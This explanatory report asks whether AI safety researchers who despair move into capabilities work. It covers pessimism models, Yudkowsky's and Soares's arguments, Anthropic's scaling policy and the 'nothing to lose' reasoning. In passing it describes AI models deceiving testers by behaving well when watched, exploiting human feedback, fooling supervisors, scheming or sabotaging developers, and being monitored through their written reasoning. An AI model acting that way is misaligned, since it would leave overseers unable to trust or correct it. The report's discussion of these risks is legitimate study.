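# Do AI safety researchers who lose hope go to work on AI capabilities?

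## What the question asks and how people could answer it with their careers

AI safety researchers and engineers try to keep advanced AI systems under human control. Some of them now expect the effort to fail. They think companies will build systems more capable than any human before anyone knows how to control them, and that the results could be as bad as human extinction. A popular claim is that once these people lose hope, they help build the technology they feared. This claim combines a belief about the future, a state of mind and a change of job, and people describe all three loosely.

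### Two kinds of work

Safety work is research or engineering meant to keep advanced AI under control and acting as intended. Its technical core is alignment research. A contributor to the online discussion *Alignment and capabilities* calls a system aligned when it is trying to do what its designer intended it to try to do. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also counts governance research, security work that stops thieves from copying a trained model, and writing and running responsible scaling policies. These policies are a lab's published rules on which safeguards must be in place before it trains or releases stronger models.

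Capabilities work is research or engineering meant to make AI systems able to do more, whatever the worker's motive. The clearest example is training a larger model on more data, which 80,000 Hours thinks probably does the most to bring very powerful AI closer. Some people do capabilities work for safety reasons. For example, they may fear an overhang, which is unused room for progress, such as idle computing power, that could suddenly be put to use later. Speeding up AI now to avoid a more dangerous jump later still counts as capabilities work.

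Frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models, employ both kinds of worker. Safety researchers also work at nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities, at government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and in universities. They are a small minority of staff at the labs. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) roughly estimated how the companies divide their staff and concluded that the safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a commentary on her column, gives her count as roughly 373 people out of more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. It also objects that nobody defined what the count measures.

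That complaint is fair, and it applies to most such figures. The remaining 96.6% are not all capabilities researchers, since labs also employ lawyers and salespeople. Some machine-learning researchers work on neither capabilities nor alignment. In *Defining alignment research*, Richard Ngo (2024) argues that most machine-learning research improves performance at some narrow task and is unlikely to carry over to general AI. He calls this applications research, and thinks popular ratios of capabilities researchers to alignment researchers are badly misleading because they omit it.

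Sorting work into safety and capabilities is even harder within a single job. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the company's research into three kinds. "Capabilities" research makes models better at tasks in general. "Alignment science" checks whether models are aligned and whether the methods for aligning them work. "Alignment capabilities" research, which the company places between the other two, develops new ways of training models to be more helpful, honest and harmless. Most of the difficulty is in classifying this middle kind.

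An engineer who improves reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is doing both safety and capabilities work. In RLHF, a model writes several answers to the same request, and people mark which they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. The method came out of alignment research and makes models better at following instructions, which also makes them better products. 80,000 Hours says that RLHF has helped people control models and has arguably sped up the whole field. Ngo observes that it makes models more obedient and also better at carrying a task through coherently.

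Other methods have the same double use. Ngo's examples include AI "critics", models that look for mistakes in another model's output. They can catch misbehaviour and also clean up the data used to train the next model.

The labs have a further reason to keep safety and capabilities work close together. Anthropic argues that some dangers may appear only in systems near human level and that some safety methods work only on large models, so safety researchers need large models to study and somebody has to build them. Critics accept the need for large models more readily than the need to build them. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits the labs with landmark safety research but predicts that any such research that can advance capabilities will do so if it is done at a lab. 80,000 Hours says that the overwhelming majority of jobs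 at these companies probably speed AI up, but guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk on balance.

A job title is weak evidence of whether someone works on safety or capabilities. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team stress-tests models to find the full extent of what they can do. That could be called capabilities work, but finding out what a model can do is an ordinary part of safety work. Ngo treats alignment and capabilities as two ends of a spectrum. He puts scaling, the building of ever larger models, near the capabilities end, agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how a reasoning agent works, near the alignment end, and RLHF in between. On this view, a researcher can move a long way towards capabilities without changing employer, and no career record would show it.

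### Pessimism, despair and distress

In this report, pessimism means a low estimate of the chance that AI development goes well. Despair is pessimism plus the belief that one's own effort cannot change the outcome. Distress is the painful mood that may accompany either.

Let p be the chance that AI goes well if a certain person keeps working on safety, and q the chance if that person stops. A pessimist thinks p is low. Someone in despair also thinks p − q is zero, or too small to bother with. A person can think p is low without thinking p − q is negligible, and the case for staying in safety work depends mostly on p − q.

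Three invented people show how the terms come apart.

Ruth tests AI models for signs of deception. She gives civilisation a 15% chance of getting through the arrival of advanced AI in good shape, and she thinks better tests could raise that figure slightly. She has started working on Saturdays because the odds are bad and she can do something about them. Ruth is a pessimist, but she isn't in despair and may not even be unhappy.

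Owen has the job next to hers and thinks things will very probably turn out fine. After two years of deadlines and a manager who rewrites his plans every month, he stops sleeping, resigns, and takes a post at a company that makes accounting software. He is distressed but not pessimistic, so counting resignations from safety teams as a measure of lost hope would wrongly include him.

Piotr agrees with Ruth about the 15% but thinks nothing he does will change it. He comes in at ten, writes competent papers and goes home at five. He is in despair, but a questionnaire about mood would miss it because he is calm.

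Suppose Piotr put the odds of a good outcome at 90% but still thought his own work made no difference. By the definition above, he would no longer be in despair, but he would have much the same reason to take a better-paid job elsewhere. If people like him do move to capabilities work, it may be mostly because they feel useless, and only a little because they are pessimistic about AI.

Some real people roughly resemble Ruth. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior scientist at Anthropic, wrote that he saw a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. The same article quotes Drake Thomas, a safety employee there, who said he would burn his equity in the company for a 1% higher chance of survival. His statement is about p − q, and someone in despair would see no point in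 such a trade. It is less clear whether Hubinger counts as a pessimist, because someone can see a 10% risk of extinction and still think a good outcome is likely. The field has no agreed threshold for pessimism, so any survey that compares pessimists with others has to pick one, and the choice may affect the result.

A researcher who loses hope in "one's own effort" may have lost hope only in a method. She may conclude that her experiments are pointless and still believe that a law or a public outcry could change things. Anthropic's 2023 document covers roughly this situation. In its pessimistic scenario, nobody can solve the safety problem even in principle, and the company's role would be to gather the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous systems. This statement of intent doesn't prove what the company would do, let alone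 its staff, but it does show that people who expect technical work to fail can still have plenty of other work to do.

### What a person can do next

Someone who expects failure has six broad choices. The first is to carry on, as Ruth and Piotr do for different reasons. People who carry on can still speak out. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that elite researchers are leading a rebellion inside their own companies.

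A second choice is to stay in research but change direction, for instance by dropping a method that looks doomed for one that might still work on much stronger systems. A third is to turn to policy or advocacy. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Rob Wiblin argues for work that holds the labs to account, done by investigative journalists, expert critics, campaigners, and employees who object loudly or quit and speak in public.

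Jacob Coxon did the last of these. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the danger of human extinction, and that his post announcing it spread widely. His departure is a well-documented case of a worried person leaving a lab, but on its own it does not show where worried people end up, because a resignation shows only which job someone left.

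The fourth choice is to work on safety in another way, such as by moving from a lab to a government institute or from research to security. The fifth is to leave AI altogether, and the sixth is to join capabilities work.

Some careers don't fit a single category. 80,000 Hours mentions seven OpenAI employees who left in 2021 to start Anthropic, partly because of differences over safety. They were looking for another route to safety, but the company they founded trains frontier models. Two researchers could reasonably classify these careers in opposite ways, and in a small sample that difference might change the finding.

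### Four claims in one

The popular claim is really four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Pessimists leave safety work more often than other people do. To test this, someone has to compare pessimists with more hopeful colleagues of similar age and experience, because people change jobs all the time. If a fifth of each group left within three years, pessimism would have explained nothing. A survey also has to reach the people who have gone. Those who have given up on a field may be the least likely to answer questions about it, which is a case of non-response bias, the distortion that arises when those who answer a survey differ from those who do not.

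2. Those who leave go to capabilities work. This requires a record of where people went and of what they did there, since a safety researcher who joins a lab may be joining its safety team. It also requires some allowance for who is hiring. Frontier labs pay well and recruit fast, so they would take a good share of leavers whatever the leavers believed. 80,000 Hours has even heard of companies suggesting to applicants for risk-reducing roles that they try out for other ones.

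3. Despair is the cause. The loss of hope has to come before the move, and the move has to be one that the person would not otherwise have made. This is the hardest of the four to establish. People have several reasons for changing jobs and tend to remember the respectable ones, and a person who has already moved may adopt a gloomier view afterwards because it makes the move easier to live with.

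4. The numbers are large enough to matter. Here the measure is counterfactual impact, the difference a person makes compared with what would have happened without them. An anonymous adviser whom 80,000 Hours quotes argued that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so that one more researcher adds about one part in 6,000. 80,000 Hours is wary of that reasoning. It also rejects the related argument that someone else would have taken the job anyway: the person a lab chooses is probably better than the runner-up, and high salaries suggest that the labs are short of talent.

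Olson's figures suggest that the fourth claim may depend more on the loss to safety than on the gain to capabilities. One person who switches reduces a safety staff of 373 by about 0.27% and adds about 0.01% to the other 10,600 or so employees. The real gap is smaller, because many of those employees do no research, and headcount is a crude measure when a few people have most of the ideas. If the loss to safety still matters more, then it matters nearly as much when a despairing researcher leaves to teach mathematics as when one moves to capabilities.

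There are four competing explanations for what people do after they lose hope. The first is that people who think the outcome is settled no longer see a reason to turn down well-paid, interesting capabilities work. The second is that people who give up on one approach put their effort into advocacy, a different route to safety, or a life outside AI. The third is that worried people deliberately join capabilities work because they expect to make the outcome better by doing it. The fourth is that pay and status draw people from safety into capabilities work while the distinction between the two fades, so a safety researcher can end up doing capabilities work without having lost hope. In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) takes the view that this distinction has lost most of its meaning.

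## Why safety researchers come to expect failure

Safety researchers who expect to fail usually have one of two reasons. Some think nobody will learn how to control very capable AI in time. Others think somebody might, but that companies won't wait for the answer and governments won't make them wait. Many people have both reasons, but the two can lead to different jobs.

### The technical case

In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *AGI Ruin*, the best-known version of the technical case for expecting failure. It lists 43 reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human mind or better, will kill everyone. Yudkowsky would settle for an AI that did some enormously useful job and had a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He thinks people could probably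 build a safe superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, but he expects them to fail because they have too little time and, at the crucial moment, only one attempt.

Engineers normally learn from failures. When a bridge collapses, they find out why and build the next one differently. But if developers make a serious mistake with an AI that can kill everyone, nobody survives to try again. Developers can practise on weaker systems first, but what they learn has to still apply to stronger ones.

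Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect AI safety efforts to fail. Some problems don't show up in weak systems. Developers can't test a fix for deception on a model too simple to deceive them, and a model clever enough to deceive them can behave well whenever they test it. People also make predictable mistakes when they judge a model's answers, so a model trained on human feedback learns to exploit those mistakes.

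He also argues that abilities carry over to new situations better than goals do. Training corrects a model's false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but a model with a slightly wrong goal may still do well on every test, which leaves training with nothing to correct. His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and for most of history human desires served that end well enough. Then people became clever enough to invent contraception, which let them satisfy those desires without having children.

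Yudkowsky thinks a careful company can't solve this by refusing to build dangerous systems, because others will build them. He expects that two years after the leading developer gains the power to destroy the world, five more will have it. The leader would therefore need to use its AI for what he calls a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building such systems, and an AI that could do that would itself be dangerous.

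A made-up example shows why this reasoning leads to such low estimates. Suppose developers must get ten things right at the first attempt, with an 80% chance at each. If the chances are independent, they get all ten right about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). So a researcher can be fairly hopeful about every part of the problem and still expect to fail. Now suppose there are ten independent safety measures, any one of which would be enough, and each has only a 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). Much of the disagreement about AI risk is over which of these cases is closer to the truth.

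Less pessimistic researchers tend to favour the second picture. They point out that the first systems to transform the world might be only about as capable as people. Such systems will have learned human concepts from vast amounts of human writing, and "do what the supervisor wants" may be one of the easier concepts to train into them. Developers could also have some AIs look for faults in others. If that worked even roughly, they could put huge numbers of AIs to work on safety research, on computer security, or on collecting evidence to persuade governments to act.

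This is a good argument against being certain of doom, but someone could accept all of it and still put the odds of success at one in five. It was easier to make a few years ago, when developers trained models almost entirely by having them predict text. Developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results and so gives it more chances to gain by fooling its supervisors.

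A reply posted under *AGI Ruin* says many alignment researchers expect no project to get far ahead of the rest, and expect smaller AI disasters to come before any that could end the world. If they are right, developers will get warnings and second chances, and there may be no single critical attempt. Their view fits development since 2022, which has been gradual enough for companies to learn from each generation of models. But Yudkowsky's claim is about systems more capable than any built so far, so he has little reason to be reassured yet.

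### Plans that miss the hard part

Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares applied similar reasoning to other people's research. He thinks an AI's abilities will at some point suddenly extend to many new fields while its alignment fails to keep up. He calls this the "sharp left turn" and asks whether each research plan would still work afterwards.

One of the plans is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), in which developers train a second AI to report what a first AI knows, including whether it is thinking about deceiving them. Soares argues that the first AI might gain many of its new abilities by thinking rather than through training, much as people got science from their culture rather than their genes, so developers might be unable to train away its bad behaviour. Its concepts might also change so much that the second AI could no longer read them. Developers could make the second AI equally capable,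 but then they would have the same problem of keeping it honest.

Soares also objects to training AIs to be truthful, because he thinks this assumes that developers already know how to give a very capable system a goal that lasts. He thinks splitting AI into many narrow services is an attempt to avoid the problem. He strongly supports interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, but thinks researchers' aims are too modest to help after the sharp left turn.

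Soares wrote both sides of these arguments as imaginary conversations and warns that he has probably misunderstood some of the plans. The arguments are therefore better evidence of why he is pessimistic than of what is wrong with his colleagues' work. A reader who finds them convincing will think AI is less likely to go well. She may also conclude that her own project would make no difference even if it succeeded, which would take her from pessimism to despair as this report defines them. Soares doesn't take that step himself, because he grants that the problem may turn out to be easy and says that people have to try to solve it to find out.

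A common reply to this pessimism is that unsolved problems tend to look hopeless to the people working on them. In 1901 Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was about fifty years away, and two years later he was flying. Alignment researchers are often confused and stuck, and they may mistake this ordinary part of research for a sign that the problem can't be solved. The field is also young. It had perhaps 150 people working full time on technical research in 2022, and about five a decade earlier.

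The reply works against a researcher whose only reason to expect failure is that she is stuck. But people can also be stuck because the problem is impossible, as those who tried to build perpetual motion machines were. The Wrights could also crash a glider and build another, while AI safety researchers may not get a second try. Adding people may not help much either, since some observers of the field complain that newcomers mostly join research programmes that are already years old and take up experienced researchers' time.

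### A field that works on what is easy

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, had hoped that the field would settle on good shared methods and then speed up. In December 2024, he wrote in *The Field of AI Alignment* that this hope was "basically dead". He compared his colleagues to the drunk in the old joke who drops his keys in the park but looks under a streetlight because he can see better there. In his view, most of them choose problems they can make progress on, whether or not solving them would help anyone survive.

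His main explanation is selection, which he illustrates with two invented newcomers. Alice spends a few months on ELK, comes to understand why it is so hard, sees that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob picks an easier topic and soon produces results. Funders can see Bob's results but can't easily measure whether they matter, so they keep paying him. After many such choices, most people in the field are like Bob.

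A third newcomer, Carol, glimpses the hard part of ELK, can't think where to begin, and turns back to something manageable before she notices she is doing it. She finds a reason afterwards, for instance that her methods only need to work on near-term AIs, which will then solve the harder problems. Wentworth adds that a chief executive who wants to win the AI race will tend to adopt whichever theory of safety is easiest to combine with racing.

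If Wentworth is right, more money and people will not bring a solution much closer, and the many researchers who have taken comfort from their field's growth would lose that comfort.

His evidence is thin, however. He assumes that most alignment research misses the point, and refers readers who disagree to other posts. He admits that he is speculating about what his colleagues are thinking. He also accepts that selection would favour easy problems even if they were the right ones to work on, so the story of Alice and Bob can explain how a field might go wrong but is not evidence that this one has. Wentworth still proposes a remedy, recruiting people with roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist and letting them form their own community.

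The story is another reason for surveys to include people who have left. Alice understood the problem best, and she is the one who gave up technical research. If many people do the same, the researchers who remain will be the more hopeful ones.

### The plan of 2024 and its troubles

Yudkowsky complained in 2022 that nobody had a plan, but by 2024 some people did. *Have we already lost?* (April 2026), a series of posts, describes that plan and explains why the series' author has lost confidence in it. The author belonged to the group whose blog post set out the idea of responsible scaling policies, so the series is partly about the author's own disappointment.

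The plan had three steps:

1. Buy time. Companies would promise to stop if their models became too dangerous, and governments might set limits that nobody could cross. A less attractive alternative was for a careful company to get many months ahead and spend the lead on safety.
2. Build AI that could do useful research, and find ways of keeping it under control. The methods could be makeshift. They had to work only on models good enough to double or triple researchers' productivity.
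3. Use those models to work out how to make superintelligence safe, in both technology and policy. People put the least effort into this step, and many hoped to improvise.

Carol's excuse about near-term AIs is roughly step two of the plan. The plan's supporters would deny that it was an excuse, because they didn't think people could solve alignment unaided in the time available. A commenter objected that only one circle, the people around the Berkeley research centre Constellation, had followed this plan, and that others in the field had worked on different ones. So the plan's troubles didn't mean everyone should lose hope equally.

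The series asks whether the AI safety community has passed the point after which doom is both likely and out of the community's control. Answering yes would be despair, as this report uses the word. The author answers no, but gives five reasons why he or she thinks things look much worse than they did in 2024.

#### Companies weakened their promises

The original idea was for companies to test their models as they built them and halt if they found dangerous abilities. *Have we already lost?* now judges that this is unlikely to work. Anthropic adopted the first such policy, and other companies followed with weaker or vaguer ones. Many of these never mention withdrawing a model from use, and the author thinks xAI may already have broken its own. Anthropic then loosened its policy.

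Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) dates from September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, describes the policy's central promise as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The promise did not depend on what competitors were doing.

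Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, makes some of the company's safety measures depend on what other developers do. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix describes two situations in which Anthropic still promises to delay. Both involve "highly capable" models, defined for now as those that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year.

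Anthropic promises to delay if it has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe was under control, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it also promises to delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

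In version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the appendix contains no promise to delay in a close race against a careless competitor, the situation pessimists worry about most. Anthropic could still choose to pause in that situation, but an employee or a regulator could no longer cite a sentence in the policy requiring it to. Anthropic had issued four further revisions by July 2026.

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that a company that paused alone might make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. In its announcement, it also said that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. It added that the US federal government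 had done little about safety, and that one company may be unable to provide some of the protections the old policy seemed to call for, such as stopping the most capable spy agencies from stealing a model.

The policy also had some successes. According to Anthropic, it pushed the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and within months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require large developers to publish such frameworks. Version 3.0 adds a public risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

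Even so, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments by making the change, and that some have stopped believing any lab's safety promises. People who test models for dangerous abilities have a particular reason to be discouraged. Under the old policy, an alarming result was supposed to stop a company that lacked safeguards. Now it might lead only to a worrying paragraph in a published report, whose effect depends on who reads it.

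#### Progress was fast and the ambitious research did not pay off

Steps two and three both needed time. *Have we already lost?* says that nobody can now rule out nearly full automation of coding by 2028. It cites METR's chart, which shows steady exponential growth, and perhaps some acceleration, in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete.

The author also judges that none of the most ambitious technical programmes has produced major results, though work on them continues. These include attempts to work out in detail how a model computes its answers and efforts to build AI scientists that pursue no goals of their own.

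But the third part of *Have we already lost?* also reports some better news. The makeshift methods have kept working on more capable models than some people expected. Models were still bad at acting covertly unless someone prompted them to. The written reasoning that many models produce before answering was still fairly honest, so developers could read it for signs of trouble. The author also had not seen models pursue consistent goals of their own or try to sabotage their developers' work.

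How much hope this gives someone depends on whether they accept the earlier argument about one critical attempt. Someone who expects gradual progress can count each generation of well-behaved models as evidence that the methods work, but the same evidence hardly changes the mind of someone who agrees with Yudkowsky, because she expects models to behave well right up until they stop. One commenter slightly regretted the good news because, if Anthropic had caught its models scheming at this stage, publishing the proof might have done more to slow AI down than anything the company had done so far. The author was also describing the models of April 2026, and a few bad incidents would be enough to undermine that assessment.

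According to the series, fast progress has had one benefit in making the dangers of AI more concrete. The author thinks people are more reasonable about concrete dangers than about abstract ones. In 2024 researchers mostly demonstrated danger with academic examples of models tricked into bad behaviour. By April 2026 they could point to Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company was keeping from the public because people might use it to break into software.

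#### Talent gathered at Anthropic

In 2024 Anthropic already employed more safety talent than any other organisation. *Have we already lost?* estimates that by 2026 Anthropic had over half of the field's safety talent, after adjusting for skill. The author gives no count, and "skill-weighted" talent would be hard to measure. The worry is that if Anthropic is wrong about an important question, or if money and status distort its judgement, most of the field will make the same mistakes.

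Several commenters disagreed. One pointed out that there are many safety organisations outside Anthropic. Another thought the claim was false for work on policy and public opinion but plausible for technical research. This commenter's reasons were that outsiders often lack the large models they need and that the labs publish late or not at all. An outside researcher may spend months on a discovery that a lab made a year ago, which could make her feel useless even if she thought AI would probably go well.

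Anthropic's success is also one of the author's two new reasons for hope. In 2024 many people doubted that it could keep up with competitors that had far more computing power, but by 2026 its best models were competitive with OpenAI's. This is very good news for anyone who thinks that a careful company in the lead could slow down at the crucial moment. But under version 3.0, Anthropic promises a delay only while its lead lasts, so the value of that promise depends on Anthropic getting well ahead, not just keeping level.

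#### The US administration was hostile

The fifth reason in *Have we already lost?* is political. It says that the administration that took office in 2025 opposed or revoked many measures that had looked promising, quarrelled with allies whose help an international agreement would need, and included officials who attack AI safety by name. It says the administration also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a failed attempt to gain leverage over the company. One commenter thought the author's harsh language was a mistake, because nobody can solve a national problem while half the voters believe they are despised.

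Part three of *Have we already lost?* offers several reasons not to give up on politics. Americans distrust AI and large technology companies, though more because of jobs and electricity than extinction. Government institutes such as the UK's still exist. The paper also says European leaders have become more willing to defy Washington, citing the troops they sent to Greenland. One commenter objected that there were only about 200 soldiers. Another questioned what European leaders could do to slow an American lab, then suggested that the Netherlands could stop supplying the equipment Taiwan uses to make advanced chips.

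In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Alfour (2026) argues that many experts have misread the political problem. He started a campaign to tell lawmakers directly about the risk of extinction from superintelligence. In his view, most politicians have never heard the case for preventing superintelligence, so they haven't rejected it. If he is right, past political failures are weak evidence about what a direct appeal could achieve. That is encouraging for people who have despaired of politics without ever speaking to a politician, but Alfour is not a neutral judge of his own campaign.

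Estimates about politics can also change quickly. According to Lawfare, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo has already revised his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal he published for delaying superintelligence. It's harder to say whether the events of summer and autumn 2026 made safety researchers in general more or less hopeful. Evan Hubinger's warning about extinction that September and Jacob Coxon's resignation were both gloomy, but one statement from each man can't show whether he had become more or less hopeful.

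### Different doubts and different jobs

A small model shows why it matters what a pessimist is pessimistic about. Let h be the chance that governments halt the development of dangerous AI. If they don't, a good outcome requires researchers to find a way of controlling it, with chance s, and developers to use that method properly, with chance u. The chance that AI goes well is then

p = h + (1 − h) × s × u

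Two hypothetical researchers, Mira and Tom, both put h at 8%. Mira doubts the science, so she puts s at 10% and u at 80%. Tom doubts the companies, so he puts s at 80% and u at 10%. Both arrive at a p of about 15%, so anyone who surveyed them only about p would put them in the same group.

Tom and Mira should want different jobs, though. For Tom, raising s by one percentage point raises p by only 0.09 points, while raising u by one point raises p by 0.74. He has little reason to run more experiments and a strong reason to work on regulation, on a lab's internal rules, or on exposing labs that break them. For Mira, the two figures are reversed, so she should stay in research if she can find work that might raise s. If she thinks nobody can raise s, her best remaining option is to try to raise h, since one point of h raises p by 0.92 points for either of them. MIRI did roughly this when it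 moved its main effort from technical research to persuading the public and policymakers.

These texts differ in much the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote mainly about s in 2022. Most of the complaints in *Have we already lost?* are about u and h, and its author is a little more hopeful about s than before. Three or four writers are too few to establish a trend, and people also pick up pessimism from their friends without working through the arguments. But someone who left technical research in 2022 because it seemed hopeless and someone who left a lab in 2026 because its promises seemed worthless had lost hope in different things.

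Neither Mira's doubts nor Tom's lead directly to capabilities work, but Tom's could if he also decides that one company would use a good safety method well while most others would misuse it. He may then want that company to win. If so, he would see making its models more capable as a way to raise u.

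## The view that despair leaves people with nothing to lose

A pessimist who joins a lab because he wants that company to win still hopes to change the outcome. The nothing-to-lose argument is for people who have no such hope. Suppose that Piotr, the invented researcher who thinks nothing he does will change the odds, has become certain of disaster. A frontier lab offers him a job training larger models, and he reasons like this:

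1. AI will kill everyone whatever I do.
2. My capabilities work will therefore do no harm.
3. The job pays better than mine and is more interesting.
4. So I may as well take it.

This argument is stronger than it may sound. Piotr has turned down higher pay for years because he thought his work might save people. If it can't, his sacrifice helps no one. He may have children who would enjoy the money, and if time is short, a dull job uses up a large share of what is left. Quitting safety work that can't succeed hurts no one. Capabilities work adds to the danger, but Piotr can say that the disaster will happen anyway.

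The argument would excuse trading shares or painting landscapes as much as joining a lab. It predicts a move to a lab only for people who find a lab's offer the most attractive, which may be true of many people with Piotr's skills.

### Looking for someone who reasoned this way

A few web searches turned up no safety researcher who says publicly that they took a capabilities job because everyone was going to die anyway. This is weak evidence that no such person exists, because the searches were far from exhaustive and anyone who had reasoned this way would have little to gain by saying so.

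The closest thing to a report from a named observer concerns top people at AI companies, rather than safety researchers who have lost hope. In The Diary Of CEO's podcast interview *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!* (2025), the former Google design ethicist Tristan Harris relayed what an unnamed friend had concluded from interviewing them. The friend compared their work to starting an exciting fire: "They feel they'll die either way, so they prefer to light it". The host, Steven Bartlett, said this matched what he had heard about private conversations in the industry.

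Harris's account is second-hand and anonymous, and it describes people at the top of AI companies, not safety researchers who lost hope. It isn't clear that these people expect AI to kill them. According to the friend, they also think digital life will inevitably replace biological life and that this would be a good thing. Harris added that some of them hope AI will let them live forever. People who expect to die of old age may gamble on AI because they have a lot to gain. Harris also described a company co-founder who would accept a 20% chance of extinction for an 80% chance of utopia, and someone with those odds in mind isn't in despair.

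Roon, a pseudonymous member of OpenAI's technical staff, has said something close to Piotr's second step. *Read the Roon*, by the blogger thezvi, records a public argument from early 2024 that began when Roon said it was idle to worry about the arrival of AGI, because nobody could control it. Roon wrote that he, half his colleagues and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, could drop dead and AGI would still happen. But he didn't think it would be a disaster. He called himself generally optimistic about AI, and said he had sometimes taken worries about releasing a model to OpenAI's leaders and had been wrong to worry each time.

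In the same exchange Connor Leahy, a critic of the labs, told a story about researchers at a leading AI organisation who became extremely depressed because they thought their company's work would doom them. Instead of resigning or protesting, they drove into the desert, took LSD, and came back feeling much less stressed. Leahy told readers to treat this rumour as "completely fictional and illustrative", though he hinted that people in Berkeley could trace it. If the story is true, it shows people relieving their distress and keeping their jobs, but it doesn't show anyone leaving safety work.

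People who write about giving up don't always mention AI jobs. *Enter the WorldsEnd* (Choudhary, 2024) announced a movement for those who expect superintelligence to end the human race before 2050. Its members would stop saving for retirement, try to avoid repaying institutions, and enjoy the time left. It doesn't recommend capabilities work. Choudhary then told readers that the announcement was an early April Fool's joke, but that it reflected some real hopelessness about alignment.

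*What would we do if alignment were futile?*, a longer discussion from 2021, comes closer to a test because it asked readers to imagine Piotr's situation by supposing that Yudkowsky was right and that nobody would solve alignment before AGI arrived. The author, who no longer endorses the post, proposed slowing AI down and spending 20 times as much on alignment research. The author guessed that the world was spending $100 million a year on alignment and that progress grew with the square root of spending, in which case $2 billion a year would achieve in five years what would otherwise take 22. The suggestions for slowing AI down ranged from persuading OpenAI and tightening export controls to American sanctions and military action against anyone who broke agreed limits on AGI research.

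Some readers went much further in their replies. One said that if every AI would destroy the world, governments should dismantle supercomputers and confiscate games consoles. Another argued that someone who accepted Yudkowsky's premises and judged actions only by their results should try to start a nuclear war between the United States and China. A third answered that a war would only delay the problem and leave civilisation less able to solve it.

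Some readers suggested capabilities work, but only as a way to help. One wanted to steer it towards systems that might cause a shocking but survivable accident, so that governments would act. Another suggested getting a job at a lab in order to obstruct it. A third thought that if an AI was going to replace humanity, people should at least try to build one that would go on to do interesting things. Nobody proposed taking a lab's money because nothing mattered any more. But these were answers to a thought experiment on a public forum, where people tend to offer their nobler ideas, and the same readers might have behaved differently if a lab had offered them a job.

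### Certain doom and harmless work

Piotr's argument assumes that doom is certain, which is hard to justify. Michael Nielsen (2025) gave a talk on why thoughtful, well-informed people disagree so strongly about whether superintelligence threatens humanity's existence. Their disagreement doesn't show that the pessimists are wrong, but someone who knows about it needs a very good reason to be certain he is right. Holden Karnofsky's *Success without dignity* describes how humanity might avoid catastrophe partly through luck. To be certain of doom, Piotr would have to rule out that possibility, even if he already finds it unlikely.

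He could drop the claim that doom is certain and say only that he can't change the outcome. That still wouldn't show that his work is harmless, because he might affect when a catastrophe happens even if he can't affect whether it happens. Yudkowsky once wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world perhaps a year later. By that estimate, backing off would give eight billion people perhaps another year of life, even if it didn't prevent the catastrophe.

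A single employee has much less influence than two companies. One critic of Roon claimed that fewer than 200 people at the forefront of AI were irreplaceable and that any one of them could affect the timing. The number is a guess from a social media post, and most lab employees would not be among the 200, but the others probably have at least some effect.

Piotr's judgement on this point may also be biased. In *What just happened?*, Ngo says that people inside AI companies developed "extremely motivated reasoning about counterfactuals", meaning convenient beliefs about what would have happened without their work. He was discussing projects that people presented as alignment research, but "someone else would do it anyway" is the same sort of belief, and a person about to accept a large salary is badly placed to assess it.

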